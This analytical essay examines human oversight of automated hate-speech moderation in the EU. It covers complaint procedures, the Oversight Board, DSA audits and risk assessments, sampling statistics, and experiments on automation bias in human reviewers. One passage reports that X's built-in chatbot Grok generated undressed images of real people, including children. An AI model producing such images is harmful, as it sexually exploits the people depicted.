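Before the DSA replaced it, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) made social networks delete illegal content in response to complaints. From October 2017, they had to delete evidently illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, and other illegal content generally within seven days. Dietrich explains that networks faced no penalty for hateful posts that nobody had complained about. The act did not expressly require a person to make these decisions, though its provisions on training and supporting staff suggest that lawmakers assumed one would.

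These complaints came from people who wanted a post taken down. They helped the target of abuse, but they gave the network a reason to delete doubtful posts, so they did little for someone who had quoted a slur. The DSA's complaint procedure is more balanced because both the person who wrote the post and the person who reported it can use it.

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask Meta's Oversight Board to review the company's decision to delete a post or leave it up. Meta set up the Board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for its platforms, with independent funding and up to forty members. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta only because the company has promised to obey them, and it could withdraw that promise. The Board can also issue policy advice, which Meta must answer publicly but need not follow.

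The Board reviews almost none of the cases it receives. It received about 20,000 when it began work in October 2020 and accepted six in its first three months, roughly one in 3,300. By April 2024 it had reassessed no more than 115. It picks the cases most likely to guide future decisions, so the football post would have a chance of review only if it raised a general question about quoted slurs.

Unlike the Board, a certified dispute body under the DSA takes any dispute within its remit but cannot bind the platform to its decision. Making these decisions binding would help users more than having the Board hear a few hundred extra cases. It would also let private bodies chosen by users order what stays online, so lawmakers would have to give platforms a proper appeal.

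### People who do not complain

In the numerical example, 34,200 of the 38,000 wrongful removals stand because the people affected never object. Dietrich expects this result to be unfair as well as incomplete, because he doesn't expect the tenth who do object to be a random sample. Some people don't know how to complain or don't trust the process, and he thinks this is particularly likely among those who are poor or have suffered discrimination.

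The same people often also have more to complain about. Enarsson cites research in which automated tools misread drag queens' language and removed their posts, and platforms more readily classified trans users' content as "adult". People of colour have also reported that platforms moderate them more heavily than white users.

Unequal complaint rates can distort what a platform knows about its filter as badly as they harm the people whose posts it deletes. Suppose a filter wrongly deletes 1,000 posts from each of two groups. In the first group, 20% of the authors complain and moderators restore 200 posts. In the second, 5% complain and moderators restore 50. Anyone who judges the filter by successful complaints will conclude that it makes four times as many mistakes with the first group, and may focus the next improvements on the wrong people.

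Organisations can close some of this gap. Under a recital of the DSA, users should be able to authorise a public body or an organisation to exercise their rights for them, and platforms should handle such organisations' complaints about wrong moderation decisions without undue delay. A migrants' association could complain on behalf of a member who writes the platform's language badly. But the member must first discover the deletion, understand the notice and know that the association exists. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content in most EU languages, but users have to complete its forms in one of seven languages.

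### When too many people complain

The opposite problem arises if too many people complain. Dietrich argues that a right to human review works only as long as most people don't use it, because if everyone did, moderators would again have to check every deletion.

The procedure would lose much of its value well before that point. It found errors efficiently in the example because authors with a good case complained ten times as often as the others. If 40% of all authors complained, whatever the merits of their case, the platform would receive 400,000 complaints and only 3.8% of them would be justified, the same share moderators would expect to find by reviewing deletions at random.

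Easier forms and language models that can draft a plausible objection in seconds will probably push complaints in this direction. The number of eligible disputes reaching Appeals Centre Europe was nine times higher in March 2026 than in April 2025, although part of the rise came from new platforms and types of dispute. Griffin and Stallman also warn that organised groups may manipulate the complaint system. Under Article 23 of the DSA, platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This rule does not address a group of a thousand people who each complain once.

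A platform shouldn't respond by making complaints difficult again. Eleven extra clicks also deter people with good cases, and probably most of all those who already complain least. Asking for a sentence of explanation is a better filter, because someone who was quoting a slur can easily say so, while a spammer has little to explain. The explanation also helps the reviewer judge the complaint.

### One correction at a time

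A complaint can succeed without changing the filter, so the next supporter who quotes the slur may also receive a statement of reasons and have to complain.

Some organisations use individual disputes to expose wider problems in moderation. The Slovak association digiQ submitted a series of posts, most of them in Slovak, attacking groups including Roma, migrants and religious minorities. The platforms' filters had missed the posts, or the platforms had never assessed them. Appeals Centre Europe found against the platforms in 84% of the digiQ cases where it saw the content. It decides each dispute separately and makes no general observations on policy in its decisions, but with digiQ's permission it passed examples to the Commission and the national regulators for their report on systemic risks. A rate that high suggests a fault in how platforms moderate Slovak, which nobody could have inferred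 from a single case.

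## The case for overseeing the system as a whole

The digiQ complaints can't show how often platforms misjudge posts in Slovak, because digiQ chose which cases to submit. Measuring the error rate requires people to judge a random sample of posts.

Dietrich wants the law to require an independent team of human experts to review a large network's whole moderation system at regular intervals. The team would look for common errors by examining users' complaints and, because some groups complain less than others, a large random sample of deleted or blocked posts.

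The team would work out which kinds of post the software typically misjudges, and the network would then have to change the software. Dietrich suggests retraining it on posts from the minorities and subcultures it often misjudges. He also suggests reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained further to produce the kind they prefer. He compares the review to the AI Act's post-market monitoring.

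Dietrich calls oversight of the system as a whole the only feasible kind of human supervision for automated hate speech removal, and he reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. People can't check millions of deletions a day. Software that picks out the hard cases will miss the ones it misclassifies, and complaints come from a small and possibly biased group of users. With system-level oversight, experts review a sample of decisions, so their workload depends on the size of the sample.

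His argument by elimination proves less than he claims. Platforms already send doubtful cases to human reviewers and handle complaints, so both are feasible, even if neither is enough. His objections show that a platform needs system-wide monitoring in addition to both, and he himself keeps complaints as a source of evidence. He also accepts that monitoring leaves some wrongful deletions uncorrected, and he defends this on moral grounds.

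The proposal leaves open several practical matters, including who appoints the experts, how large the sample should be and what happens if a network refuses to change its software. The sample contains only removed posts, although Dietrich argues that hateful posts left online also threaten free expression.

### Judging the system instead of the post

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues more broadly that moderation is closer to public administration than to the work of a court, and that the key decisions happen "upstream" of any individual case. She says lawmakers tend to picture moderation as an online court, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another, so they give users ever more rights to have their own case reviewed. Douek argues that this approach produces "accountability theatre" at the scale and speed of online speech.

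For the football post, the upstream decisions include which posts the company used to train the filter, whether anyone tested it on quotations, and what confidence threshold it had to meet before deleting a post. A dispute body can restore the post without reviewing any of these decisions. Suppose the platform lowers the threshold, and the filter then deletes 10,000 more abusive posts a day but also 3,000 more harmless ones. No single appeal would require the dispute body to decide whether that change was worthwhile.

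Errors are unavoidable in content moderation at scale, as Douek argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021), so platforms and regulators have to ask which rates and kinds of error are acceptable. A platform might reasonably tolerate more wrongful deletions during a wave of threats than in an ordinary week.

A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, summarises the approach as learning from administrative law instead of judicial process. The measures include audits, impact assessments and separating moderation staff from departments whose interests conflict with moderation. For example, a sales team that wants to please a big advertiser should not be able to overrule moderators.

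Kate Klonick replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that earlier scholars had already described content moderation as a system. The dispute is mostly about who deserves credit.

Griffin and Stallman, writing on Verfassungsblog, apply similar reasoning to software that compares uploads with a database of reference files, as YouTube's copyright system does. If somebody has wrongly registered an old folk recording as their own, the software will keep blocking uploads of it. Correcting the database entry prevents all later errors, whereas each successful complaint may fix only one.

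### What a random sample can measure

Suppose that 5% of a platform's removals are wrong, though nobody knows this yet. Reviewers draw some removals at random and judge each one. In about 95% of such samples, the error rate they find will differ from the true rate by no more than

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate and n is the number of posts in the sample. With 1,000 posts, the square root is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.0069. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0135, which is about 1.4 percentage points. The reviewers will therefore usually find a rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 10,000 posts the margin shrinks to 0.4 points.

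The total number of removals doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of 10,000 posts gives as precise an estimate for a platform with a hundred million removals as for one with a million, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

Random sampling works less well for small groups. If one group's posts make up 1% of removals, a random sample of 10,000 removals will include only about 100 of that group's posts.

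| Sample | Posts | Expected wrongful removals at a 5% rate | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All removals | 1,000 | 50 | ±1.4 |
| All removals | 10,000 | 500 | ±0.4 |
| The group's share of the larger sample | 100 | 5 | ±4.3 |
| A separate sample of the group | 1,000 | 50 | ±1.4 |

A margin of 4.3 points is too wide to be of much use when the rate is 5%. Suppose the filter is wrong about this group 10% of the time, twice as often as about everyone else. The reviewers would find around ten errors in the 100 posts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%, so they couldn't be confident that the group was worse off. They wouldn't notice the problem from the overall rate either, because it would rise only from 5% to 5.05%.

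The reviewers therefore need to sample the group separately. With 1,000 of its removals, they would find a rate of 10%, give or take 1.9 points, and the difference would be obvious. To calculate the rate for the whole platform, they have to count the group at its real weight of 1%. If they pooled 1,000 posts from the group with 9,000 others, they would report an overall rate of 5.5%.

Someone also has to decide in advance which groups to compare. After Facebook removed a post nearly identical to one by Al Jazeera, Meta's Oversight Board recommended an independent examination of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias (the Dangerous Speech Project's *Content moderation needs auditing at scale starting with Israel and Palestine*). A platform can easily sort posts by language, but it often doesn't know an author's religion or ethnicity, and guessing would be unwise. Reviewers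 may therefore have to group posts by dialect, topic or features such as a slur in quotation marks.

The work is manageable. A sample of 1,000 removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages comes to 24,000 posts. At three minutes per post, reviewing them would take 1,200 hours, or a week's work for thirty people.

Missed violations are harder to measure, because reviewers have to look for them among the posts that stayed up, most of which are harmless. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten violations, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. To estimate it to within a fifth, reviewers would need to read about 96,000 posts. They can reduce this number by sampling more heavily from posts that users reported or the software found borderline, and correcting for this in the estimate. They still have to sample some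 of the remaining posts, or they will miss coded abuse that neither users nor the software detected.

The margins are also calculated as if the reviewers were always right. Suppose 5% of removals are wrongful, and the reviewers recognise only 80% of those and mistakenly object to 2% of the correct ones. In a sample of 10,000, they would find 400 of the 500 wrongful removals but also count 190 correct ones as wrongful, and so report a rate of 5.9%. Reading more posts doesn't correct this. Having two people judge each post independently, with a third to settle disagreements, probably helps more.

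### What the Digital Services Act already requires

The DSA contains much of what Dietrich asks for, at least for the largest services. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of these services in August 2026, bringing the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design and use of their services. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The companies must consider how their moderation systems affect these risks. They should therefore assess the risk to free expression from a filter that wrongly deletes posts in Slovak, as well as the risk from a filter that leaves up abuse of Roma.

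Under Article 35, the company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. It might retrain the filter, hire more Slovak speakers or change how quickly it handles reports.

Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, at the company's expense. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor also recommends changes, and the company has a month to report how it is carrying them out. The company may decline a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes what it will do instead.

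Article 40 gives regulators, and researchers vetted by a national regulator, access to the companies' data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. A university could apply for data on removals of Slovak-language content and estimate the error rate itself. Of the four articles, only this one gives data access to people who do not work for a regulator and whom the platform neither chose nor paid.

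The regulators also share what they learn. On 1 July 2026, their joint body, the European Board for Digital Services, adopted its second annual report on systemic risks, according to AKOS's *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026).

None of these articles obliges an independent person to reread a random sample of removals. The closest requirement is the duty in Article 15 to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, which Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down by official language. The platform measures its own accuracy and can choose a method that suits it. The Commission's public Transparency Database records platforms' reasons for their decisions, but not whether the decisions were right.

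### Review before launch

The DSA also requires a company to assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. This is ex-ante oversight, because people judge the system before the feature affects anyone, but they judge it as a whole rather than a single decision. Joó (2025), in *The Impact of Very Large Online Platforms on Fundamental Rights*, describes the DSA as an ex-ante framework for protecting rights, but adds that its effectiveness remains uncertain without developed case law.

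The time needed for such a review doesn't grow with each decision. Suppose a team spends 2,000 hours testing a new hate speech filter before launch. Moderators who approved deletions one at a time, at thirty seconds each, would spend the same 2,000 hours on 240,000 posts, which a filter deleting a million posts a day would get through in less than six hours. The testers could include several hundred posts that quote slurs to condemn them, and if the filter deleted most of these, the company could fix it before the football match.

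Dietrich's conclusion that only ex-post monitoring is feasible is therefore too strong. Review before launch can handle the same volume and prevents some errors that monitoring would detect only after they happened. It can't replace monitoring, because testers will overlook some kinds of post and people will invent new insults after launch.

The best-known case is TikTok Lite, a version of the TikTok app. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in April 2024 with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission was concerned that the programme could be addictive, especially for children, and suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks before launch. It opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to order a suspension. TikTok suspended the programme two days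 later. In August the company committed to withdraw it permanently from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding.

The TikTok Lite case did not concern deleting posts, but it shows that regulators can stop a feature within days. It is less useful as a precedent because the Commission closed it with commitments, without finding that TikTok had broken the law, so nobody had to decide which features have a "critical impact". The Commission also acted after the launch, whereas the rule is meant to have the assessment done beforehand.

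A much graver case followed in late 2025 and early 2026, when users of X could ask Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The targets included children, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). If X did not, it may have infringed Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the Digital Services Act, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The investigation was still open in December 2026.

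X had published three annual risk reports by then, and Vergnolle finds that none of them assessed Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly treated this as a problem with images made elsewhere (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). Vergnolle wants the Commission to make clear that platforms can't leave integrated services out of their assessments. Without such a rule, a company can avoid a finding of risk by not assessing the service.

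The auditors haven't settled when a new feature needs a risk assessment either, and they judge companies by a standard that the companies largely define themselves. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, in which the auditor recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess a new feature. None of the three auditors named a feature that should have been assessed.

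### Who chooses the auditor

Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. To limit the resulting pressure, the law bans fees that depend on the audit's result and excludes auditors that sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. But the platform can still choose a different firm for the next audit.

X did so after the first round. Albert recounts that its auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. It also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their reach. X had presented the policy only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI expected it to consider whether the policy also created risks.

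X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's ongoing investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

Some EU laws require companies to change auditors regularly to protect independence, so a change isn't suspicious in itself. But X's new auditor, BDO, belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises auditors to withhold their opinion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. X could therefore expect BDO to say less than FTI had. In the first round, auditors had already withheld their opinions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

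Auditors currently give the least scrutiny to the platforms under most suspicion. Their stated reason for giving no opinion is that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. The first reason is a better argument for a cautious opinion than for no opinion. An auditor who has read 10,000 removals can report what they contained, whatever the Commission knows.

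The Commission could choose the auditors itself and recover the cost from the platforms, which already pay it an annual supervisory fee. Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 37 to allow this. The change would also bring the DSA closer to Dietrich's independent team, although a regulator that picks the auditors may find it awkward when they contradict its investigation.

### What the audits have found

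KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits. KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in their reputation, but its figures are not especially flattering. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. On individual obligations, 79% of opinions were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative.

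On the central duties, clean results were much rarer:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce them (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Even a positive audit opinion may mean little. Albert read all nineteen reports from the first round and concluded that auditors mostly checked procedure. They looked at whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure. A platform with its paperwork in order could pass such a check even if its filter deleted most quoted slurs.

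The opinions on complaint handling raise the same doubt. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. Nine in ten platforms received a positive opinion on it, and the rest received a positive opinion with comments. Lawyers still disagree about whether a person has to decide each complaint, so it is hard to know what the platforms did to pass.

The most important finding for measuring wrongful removals is that data are missing. KPMG reports that auditors criticised transparency reports for omitting the accuracy and error rates of automated tools, and that some platforms did not publish accuracy figures for each language. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the eight largest social media platforms after the Commission had harmonised the reporting rules, and still found that compliance and data quality varied. A regulator may therefore lack the data to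 compare wrongful deletions in Slovak and German.

Auditors have begun to check whether platforms keep their promises under a voluntary code on hate speech. Five of the seven large platforms that signed it included the results in their 2025 audit reports, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. These checks are useful for people who receive abuse, but a platform that is audited on how well it removes hate speech, and publishes no error rate for its removals, has a reason to delete doubtful posts.

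Audits have so far produced little evidence about Article 40. KPMG found no negative opinions on data access, but it also found that testing was limited. New rules have since widened what researchers can request.

### Whether platforms change anything

Some figures suggest that they do. The share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds. Negative opinions on statements of reasons fell from 26% to 5%, so a user whose post is removed is probably more likely than before to get a proper explanation. But negative opinions on how platforms tell people the outcome of their reports about content rose from 15% to 43%.

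These trends are only rough evidence, because the set of audited platforms changed and some auditors withheld opinions. For example, X's new audit contains no negative opinion on any single obligation, according to KPMG, although X had refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk.

Pornhub responded more openly. It again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Only a regulator or a court can force the company to act on the auditor's finding.

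The Commission has slowly started to do so. By January 2026 it had opened 15 investigations under the DSA and concluded three, by KPMG's count. One of these ended in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. In July 2026 it approved X's action plan for complying with the DSA (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)). It has also fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.

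Clear official standards may change platforms' behaviour more than general duties do. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies compared their practices with these guidelines in their 2026 assessments. Snapchat added new risks to its list, including the recruitment of children into crime. Similar guidelines on wrongful removals could specify how large a sample platforms must draw, for which languages, and who judges the posts. Auditors could then test whether platforms met these standards, as well as checking their paperwork.

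The Commission's evaluation of the DSA is the obvious occasion to make this case. The Commission opened it for comments on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists complaint handling and out-of-court disputes among the provisions under review. The list doesn't mention risk assessments or audits, though it is not exhaustive.

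## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Every form of oversight depends on somebody noticing that the software is wrong, whether a moderator approving one deletion or an auditor judging a sample of a thousand. If people are bad at noticing errors, legally requiring them to review decisions earlier or later in the process will help little.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks human reviewers are bad at catching machine errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause, because a person was nominally in control.

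An ineffective safeguard can be worse than none. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses one claim in ten. If no staff were involved, the office using it would soon have to defend it in public. But when a caseworker confirms each refusal, the office can answer that a human checks every case, and nobody has to fix the system.

In *Human Control over Automation* (2020), published before the AI Act existed, the Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu argues that the EU ignored decades of research on how badly people supervise machines in its policy documents on AI. She traces the optimism in these documents to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951 for air traffic control. Fitts thought people were better at judgement and improvisation, and machines at speed and computation, which makes it seem that the two would work well together.

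Later research was much more pessimistic. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people with the parts they couldn't automate, along with the task of monitoring the machine. People get bored monitoring, stop responding to alarms and lose the skills they need when they have to take over. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias in Article 14(4)(b), so lawmakers were aware of some of these problems by then.

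In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" and compare it to greenwashing. The phrase fits a remotely operated robot, because information flows from the robot's sensors to the operator and instructions flow back. A loan decision has no such return path. Calling the loan officer "in the loop" doesn't tell an applicant what the officer sees, when she can step in or whether stepping in makes any difference. Wilson and colleagues also point out that the label can bring a legal advantage, since the GDPR's protections against automated decisions cover only those made solely by automated means. The SCHUFA judgment and the Amsterdam ruling on Uber have narrowed that loophole.

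A person who fails to catch a machine's error may also be blamed for it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact. Elish studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Koulu recounts that both were officially attributed to human error, although the design of the system had contributed to what the operators did. A moderator who has a few seconds per post and lets a real threat through could be blamed in much the same way.

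The EDPS favours human oversight but concedes much of this. It lists twelve common assumptions that it considers flawed, including that a system will hand over control when it cannot handle a situation, that operators know what to do, and that a person can make up for a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates the problem with the last assumption. Its suppliers relied on doctors to catch unsuitable recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge them.

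These critics have a good case against assuming that human oversight works, but the experimental evidence on whether people are incapable of it is more mixed.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Most of the best experiments come from medicine, where researchers can usually establish the right answer.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image to a standard category based on how suspicious it looked, and a supposed AI system suggested a category. Its suggestions were right for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

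| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong. But the suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, and the review article *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to everyday practice. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a product that a hospital would buy. The experiment also compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

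Experience seems to matter more for some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share did not change for very experienced readers.

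Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians, all trained in using AI. Half received sound diagnostic advice from a language model, and half received advice that contained errors. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. The difference of 11.6 percentage points is substantial, though much smaller than the drop in the mammogram experiment.

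### The knee scans

The most quoted figure comes from a study of knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors doctors made with AI help. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to judge from 200 scans whether a ligament had torn. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with the software's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart and in random order.

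Using the software, the clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these mistakes (45.5%), a clinician who had been right without the software switched to its wrong diagnosis. Some of those switches may be due to chance, since people who read the same scan twice don't always reach the same diagnosis.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the figure as Article 14(4)(b) failing in exactly the way lawmakers foresaw. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, has a point when he argues that a regulator can check whether a company appointed and trained an overseer, but can hardly see whether that overseer is still able to disagree. The 45.5% is weaker support for this than it looks, because it is a share of a small number of remaining errors. The breakdown of all 8,000 readings gives a different impression:

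| Software's diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians correct without it | Clinicians correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 87% | 96% |

The second row shows automation bias. When the software was wrong, seeing its answer cut the clinicians' accuracy from 77% to 67%. But they still caught two thirds of its errors and almost never replaced its right answers with wrong ones. Together, the clinicians and the software were right 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the software alone and 87% for the clinicians alone.

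Differences in task and preparation may explain why these clinicians resisted bad advice so much better than the radiologists. Choosing the right category for a mammogram may be harder than the clinicians' task. Wang and colleagues also told the clinicians how well the software had performed, showed them examples of its mistakes, displayed its confidence with each diagnosis and warned them not to rely on it when confidence was low. The radiologists started with ten correct suggestions in a row, which is probably closer to what most people experience with a good commercial product.

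Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the software had misled them. Asking reviewers may therefore not be a reliable way to check for automation bias.

### Reviewers who could disagree but don't

An employee reviewing a decision may want to meet a target or please a manager as well as get the decision right. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. According to the EDPS, some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, some from a version without that aim, and others received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had spelled those interests out.

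This is more troubling than the medical results because the professionals had little inclination to correct one kind of error, and a better screen or a longer deadline would not change that.

Management can produce the same result in public offices. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted the unemployed into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were supposed to validate software-generated notices. Many processed them without proper review, and their performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

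Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. According to an external audit that the EDPS cites, they followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the 98 refusals in 100 that the caseworkers confirmed, that figure doesn't show whether reviewers catch the system's errors. To find out, an auditor would have to count how often the police departed from the system's recommendation when it was wrong.

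### A good reviewer who makes things worse

A reviewer who catches errors can still increase the total number of errors by reversing correct decisions. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. She catches 80% of the errors, which would be an excellent result in most of the experiments above, but she also reverses 10% of the correct decisions. She fixes 16 errors and introduces 98 new ones, so 102 decisions are now wrong instead of 20.

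The general rule is short. Let p be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. She reduces the total number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

A reviewer who corrects 80% of the software's wrong decisions but wrongly reverses 10% of its correct ones reduces the total number of errors only if the software is wrong in more than about 11% of cases. If the software is wrong in only 2% of cases, a reviewer with the same correction rate must wrongly reverse less than about 1.6% of its correct decisions to reduce the total.

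In the earlier example of a platform that proposes a million removals, the share of wrong ones depended on which cases reached a person. The same reviewer does very differently in each group:

| Per 1,000 cases | Wrong before review | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence removals (2% wrong) | 20 | 16 | 98 | 102 |
| All proposed removals (3.8% wrong) | 38 | 30 | 96 | 104 |
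| Low-confidence removals (20% wrong) | 200 | 160 | 80 | 120 |
| Removals that users complain about (28% wrong) | 280 | 224 | 72 | 128 |

The moderator nearly triples the errors if she approves every removal in advance, but cuts them by 40% or more if she sees only the doubtful cases or the complaints. This is a better argument against reviewing every removal in advance than the number of moderators it would take, since hiring more moderators like her would not solve this problem. It also explains why human checks suit air passenger screening, where most of the software's matches are wrong.

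The table applies the same reviewer accuracy to doubtful posts as to clear ones, which favours the reviewer, because posts that are hard for software to classify are often hard for people too. Its 10% rate of wrongful reversals, however, is high. The clinicians in the knee study caught 67% of the software's errors and wrongly reversed only 0.7% of its correct diagnoses. Reviewers with those rates would improve even a system that was wrong in just 2% of cases.

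Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. In the first row, the reviewer leaves 98 abusive posts online to correct 16 wrongful removals, which makes sense only if wrongly deleting a post is at least six times as bad as leaving an abusive one up. Few people would accept that for threats. In a benefits office, the same trade might be reasonable, because wrongly refusing a family its rent money can easily do six times as much harm as paying someone who doesn't qualify.

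This arithmetic helps explain a result that sceptics cite. Wilson and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI worked together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. When the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance, and when it didn't, the combination did better.

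That is roughly what the formula predicts. When the software is better than the reviewer, the reviewer has few errors to catch and many correct decisions they could wrongly change. But outperforming the better of the two is a demanding test, and a combination can fail it while still greatly improving on what people did before. The knee scans are also an exception, because the software was slightly better than the average clinician and the two together did better than either alone.

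### Two reviewers instead of one

The EDPS recommends the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks important decisions. How much this helps depends on what the two people have to agree on.

A second reviewer, equally good and judging each case independently, could join the one in the first row of the table. If the platform reverses the software only when both reviewers want to, they catch 64% of the errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions. About 17 of the 1,000 decisions end up wrong, slightly fewer than the 20 the software got wrong alone. If one objection is enough, they catch 96% of the errors but wrongly reverse 19% of the correct decisions, which leaves about 187 wrong.

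The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is of the second type, since one objection is enough to block a match. This makes sense at a football club's gates, where mistakenly letting in a banned supporter is less serious than turning away someone who merely looks like him. For hate speech, where both kinds of error do real damage, the first type would usually be better.

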